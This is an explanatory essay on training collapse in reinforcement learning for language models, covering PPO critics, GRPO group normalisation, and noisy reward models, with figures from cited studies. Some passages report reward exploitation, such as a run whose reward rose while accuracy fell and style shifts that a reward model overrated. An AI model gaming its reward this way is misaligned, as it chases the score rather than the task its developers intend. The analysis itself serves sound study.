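Every agent in the Atari experiments had a value function, so those experiments couldn't show what happens without one. Researchers train language models both with and without a learned value function, or critic, which makes that comparison possible. If performance collapses without a critic, errors in a value function can't have caused that collapse.

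Most of these experiments base rewards on automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer is right. The experiments are therefore less like training on human feedback, but easier to interpret because human error can't explain a collapse.

### One reward for a whole answer

When PPO trains a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward normally comes only when the model finishes its answer, though some versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before each token, the critic estimates the final reward. The discount factor γ is usually 1, so for every token except the last, the TD error δ is the change in the critic's estimate.

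PPO turns these TD errors into advantages with a formula called generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

Aₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage depends on the critic. At λ = 0, the advantage is the change in the critic's estimate from before the token to after it. At λ = 1, the later estimates cancel, so the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate before the token. The critic's training target is Aₜ + V(sₜ), which at λ = 1 is the final reward.

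Suppose a three-token answer gets a reward of 1:

| Token | Critic's estimate before it | TD error | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

If the reward model should have given 0 instead of that 1, every advantage in the last column is too high by 1. PPO then makes all three tokens more likely when it should make them less likely. At λ = 0.95, the error shrinks by 5% with each earlier token, but so does the effect of a correct reward.

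The critic learns from the same mistaken rewards as the policy. If the reward model overrates all answers to a prompt by the same amount, the critic's estimates eventually rise by that amount too, and the error cancels out of the advantage. If it overrates only one kind of answer, the error stays in the advantage, and even an accurate critic can't remove it.

### A critic that starts with the wrong estimates

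Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, since both read text and output a number. But a reward model learns to score finished answers, and the critic also has to score partial ones. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that starting the critic this way can ruin training when a model reasons at length before answering. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The model's answers soon became much shorter, and its test scores fell.

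The checker judged only the final answer and did not favour short reasoning, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages. Reward models tend to give lower scores to less complete text. When one was used as a critic, its estimates therefore rose as the answer grew, and each rise counted as a positive TD error. Because GAE adds up the errors that follow a token, early tokens got the most inflated advantages. The researchers attribute the shortening to this pattern.

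Part of this bias should cancel out. If every next token leads to an equally underrated state, the update doesn't favour any of them on average, just as a trainer who becomes equally strict about every action doesn't change what COACH learns. The bias doesn't cancel for the token that ends the answer, because that token brings the actual reward instead of another estimate from the critic.

Suppose a model halfway through a problem would be right 30% of the time if it stopped now, for an average reward of −0.4, and 60% of the time if it continued, for an average of +0.2. If the critic values all unfinished reasoning at −0.8, stopping looks 0.4 better than continuing when it is actually 0.6 worse. A λ of 0.95 hardly corrects this error in a long answer, because about 95% of the weight falls on the critic's estimates for the next 60 tokens.

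The same λ also makes the critic's errors slow to correct. The final reward has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, in the target for a token 100 places earlier. The rest of the target is bootstrapped from the critic's own estimates.

### What repairing the critic recovers

Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on the actual rewards of answers from a fixed policy, which they called value pretraining. They then used λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so the critic no longer bootstrapped, and kept λ = 0.95 for the actor's advantages.

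After value pretraining, the model's answers stopped getting shorter. With both changes, the model solved 41.9% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 5.6% under standard PPO and 35.8% under GRPO, which has no critic. The checker and the task stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that a faulty value function caused the collapse.

The evidence for using separate λ settings is less clear. Without them, the score was 29.4%, but three of that version's four published test results match those for λ = 1 in both the actor and the critic. The 29.4% may therefore reflect harm from noisier actor advantages, not from a bootstrapped critic. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, performance was best when the actor's λ was 0.95 to 0.99, so noise in the critic's targets evidently did less harm than noise in the actor's advantages.

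An overlapping team extended the method. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, combined seven changes to PPO and removed them one at a time. They also compared the results with DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. The scores are average percentages of AIME 2024 problems solved:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ settings | 33 |
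| VAPO without adjusting λ to answer length | 45 |
| VAPO without a looser limit on raising token probabilities | 46 |
| DAPO (no critic) | 50 |
| VAPO without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of right answers | 54 |
| VAPO without repeated sampling of each question | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

The three most important changes all concern the critic or how the actor uses it. Without value pretraining, the model collapsed in the same way as it did under standard PPO. The full version scored 60 to 61 in three separate runs, none of which crashed.

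VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO overstates the benefit of having a critic, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate correct answers, which doesn't involve the critic. Without this extra training, the lead falls to 4 points. Still, a critic-based method can at least match a good critic-free one if its value estimates are sound.

VAPO depends heavily on its critic's value estimates. It sets the actor's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05 l) for an answer of l tokens, which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. In a 10,000-token answer, the final reward has a direct weight of about two billionths in the first token's advantage estimate, so almost everything the actor learns about its early tokens comes through the critic.

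These results apply to long reasoning tasks with automatic checks. They show that a critic can cause a collapse when the rewards are accurate, but not how often this happens with rewards from human preferences, or whether noisy rewards make the critic's errors worse.

### Comparing answers within a group

GRPO avoids these problems by replacing the critic with a comparison between answers to the same prompt. Answer i gets the advantage

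Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. The method saves the memory a critic would need, but Wang, Li and colleagues point out in *SPPO* that sampling several answers per prompt slows training.

Noisy rewards still affect training when the critic is removed. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to a question and the checker marks one of them right. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The mistakenly accepted answer gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33 = 2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. The push toward the accepted answer is therefore as large as the push away from the other seven combined.

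If a critic correctly predicted 0 for this question and λ were 1, the mistaken answer would get an advantage of 1 and the others 0, before any rescaling. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the mistaken answer's advantage larger, and the advantage grows with the size of the group. A single accepted answer among G gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 3.87 for a group of 16.

If the checker's mistakes fall on wrong answers at random, their effects cancel out over many groups. Each wrong answer has a 1-in-8 chance of getting +2.65 and a 7-in-8 chance of getting −0.38, which averages to 0. If the mistakes always favour the same kind of answer, their effects add up. This is why correcting the reward model, as CleanRM does, can improve a language model trained without a critic.

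Reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score. If eight answers are equally good and their scores differ only by random errors of about 0.01, dividing by the standard deviation of the scores turns those errors into advantages of ordinary size. Noise therefore makes up a larger share of the update when the answers differ less in quality.

### Collapses without a critic

If collapse required a faulty value function, models trained with GRPO should never collapse. They do, and the causes vary.

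In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied attempts to make a small Qwen model reason more briefly. They trained it with GRPO on maths problems, using an automatic checker and various adjustments for length. All eight methods that applied a gradual length adjustment to wrong answers led to collapse, compared with one of the six other runs. The table gives the share of test problems solved and the average number of tokens per answer:

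| Training step | Bonus for short right answers, first run | Same bonus, second run | Same bonus plus a slight adjustment for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2%, 5,142 | 87.8%, 4,753 | 89.2%, 4,666 |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 |

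Lee and colleagues trace the problem to division by the standard deviation. If all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only by the length adjustment. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of that adjustment, so a maximum penalty of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.3. The updates therefore stay large even when the differences in length become trivial. The resulting advantages are bounded, although the paper describes them as growing without limit as the lengths become more alike. With two answers, they are always +1 and −1, and with 16, none can exceed 3.87.

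The direction of the push is less certain. The explanation assumes that longer wrong answers lose more reward, but the formula printed for the slight adjustment subtracts less from them. The formula could contain a misprint, but if it doesn't, the explanation doesn't fit those runs.

The second run in the table had no adjustment for wrong answers. A right answer of l tokens earned 1 + 0.3 × (1 − l/8,192), excluding a separate reward for correct formatting. With the average lengths in the table, the expected reward fell from about 1.05 at step 400 to 0.76 at step 1,200, so the model was getting worse by its training reward as well as by the true score. Reward exploitation would have raised the earned reward, and the run used no value function, so the most likely cause is the policy update.

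Other critic-free runs do look like reward exploitation. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes failures from a series of small-scale projects that used GRPO and related methods with automatic checks. In one case, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another, a search agent's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, collapsed at step 30. Verma also warns about unreliable measurements, citing a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

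A correct reward can also be too coarse to separate useful steps from useless ones. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, trained language models to answer questions by searching an encyclopedia several times. Under GRPO, with a reward based only on the final answer and its format, performance collapsed after about 400 training steps. Every search in an attempt got the same reward, so useful searches scored low when the attempt failed and pointless ones got full credit when it succeeded. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a very noisy reward for individual searches, although the check on the final answer was accurate.

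To reduce this noise, a second language model read the whole attempt and the right answer, then marked each search as good or bad. Adding these marks to the advantages largely prevented the collapse. The second model was called a "critic", but it judged past actions with hindsight instead of forecasting future reward, so it was not a value function. It still supplied the step-by-step credit that a good value function can provide, so training without a value function may have contributed to the instability in this task.

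### A critic that reversed the order of actions

Training has collapsed without a critic, so a value function isn't necessary for failure, but it can still cause one. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) measured a critic's errors directly, which the Atari studies did not do. Their agent, a small neural network rather than a language model, bid in five consecutive auctions against a rival that always bid 5. It paid for each win immediately but received the value of its purchases only at the end. An agent that lost every auction earned 0.

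In several runs, an actor-critic agent learned to bid profitably and then began to lose every auction. The researchers examined one of these runs near its collapse. For a state with two decisions left, they compared the action values implied by the critic with reference values, which they calculated by simulating the rest of the episode under the same policy:

| Bid | Immediate reward | Reference action value | Value implied by the critic |
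|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 5 (loses) | 0 | about 10 | about 0 |
| Just above 5 (wins) | about −5 | about 15 | about −5 |

Since winning cost 5 immediately, the future must have been worth about 20 after a win and 10 after a loss. The critic valued both futures at about 0, so its estimates included the cost of winning but not the benefit, and the actor's updates favoured losing bids. Once an agent loses every auction, its experience no longer contains examples of the benefits of winning, which makes recovery difficult.

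This is value error in the strict sense, with exact rewards and no human feedback. But it comes from one state in one run, and Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether replacing the faulty critic with an accurate one would prevent the collapse. Agents that learned from actual returns, without bootstrapping, also collapsed in some runs with a fixed learning rate.

A further comparison provides more evidence against the critic. The researchers limited the size of each update and made the policy's output respond more smoothly. At the two larger update sizes, all the agents that learned from actual returns kept high scores, including those that used a value network as a baseline, but five of the six actor-critic agents still collapsed. The baseline network learned from complete returns, while the critic learned from its own later estimates. This fits the finding by Yuan and colleagues that a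 critic trained on complete returns works better, although the two tasks have little else in common.

A well-designed critic might reduce the effect of noisy rewards. *VRPO* (2026) describes a value model with extra training objectives that help it filter out irrelevant detail and pick out key words. VRPO consistently outperformed ordinary PPO and GRPO in dialogue and on maths and science questions, with rewards from both fixed rules and reward models.

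### Noisy reward models and bounded rewards

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) provides the most direct evidence about human preferences. Wang, Lee and colleagues trained reward models on 82,000 pairs of answers, about 46,000 of which had human judgements. The rest paired a good answer from a weaker language model with a bad one from a stronger model. They then trained language models on the reward models' scores using GRPO, which has no critic.

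With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, training soon became unstable. The team tried two remedies in turn, and the best checkpoint before collapse came later each time:

| Method | Step of best checkpoint | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard score, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every token | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Equal weight for every answer | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Equal weight for every answer, with bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

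One remedy limits the influence of long answers. If one answer has 900 tokens and another has 100, giving every token equal weight lets the longer answer supply 90% of the update. Equal token weighting raised the score in VAPO, which used an automatic checker, but it contributed to runaway growth in answer length with a 7B reward model. The better choice therefore seems to depend on the reward.

To bound the rewards, Wang and colleagues subtracted the group's mean from each score, divided by the group's standard deviation and applied the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. In a group with one extreme score and seven equal ones, the outlier falls from 2.65 to 0.99, while the others barely change, from −0.38 to −0.36. The tanh step must come last, because normalising the group again afterwards would restore 2.65 and −0.38 exactly.

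With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, these measures were unnecessary. A language model trained without them scored 91.0 on Arena-Hard, and one trained with them scored 90.0. The two sets of runs trained different language models, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward model's size. But the team also trained the same language model against reward models of several sizes. Training against the 7B reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while training against the 72B model kept lengths much more stable and led to the best style-adjusted results.

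GRPO has no value function, so these failures probably come from the reward model or the policy update. The team also found that training often became unstable or collapsed when prompts were unlike those in the reward model's training data, which again suggests errors in the reward.

Bounding the rewards delayed the collapse but didn't make the reward model more accurate. It moved the best checkpoint 400 steps later and raised the ordinary Arena-Hard score, but the style-adjusted score fell slightly, from 46.6 to 45.8. Some of the apparent progress in those extra steps probably came from a change in style that the reward model scored more highly.
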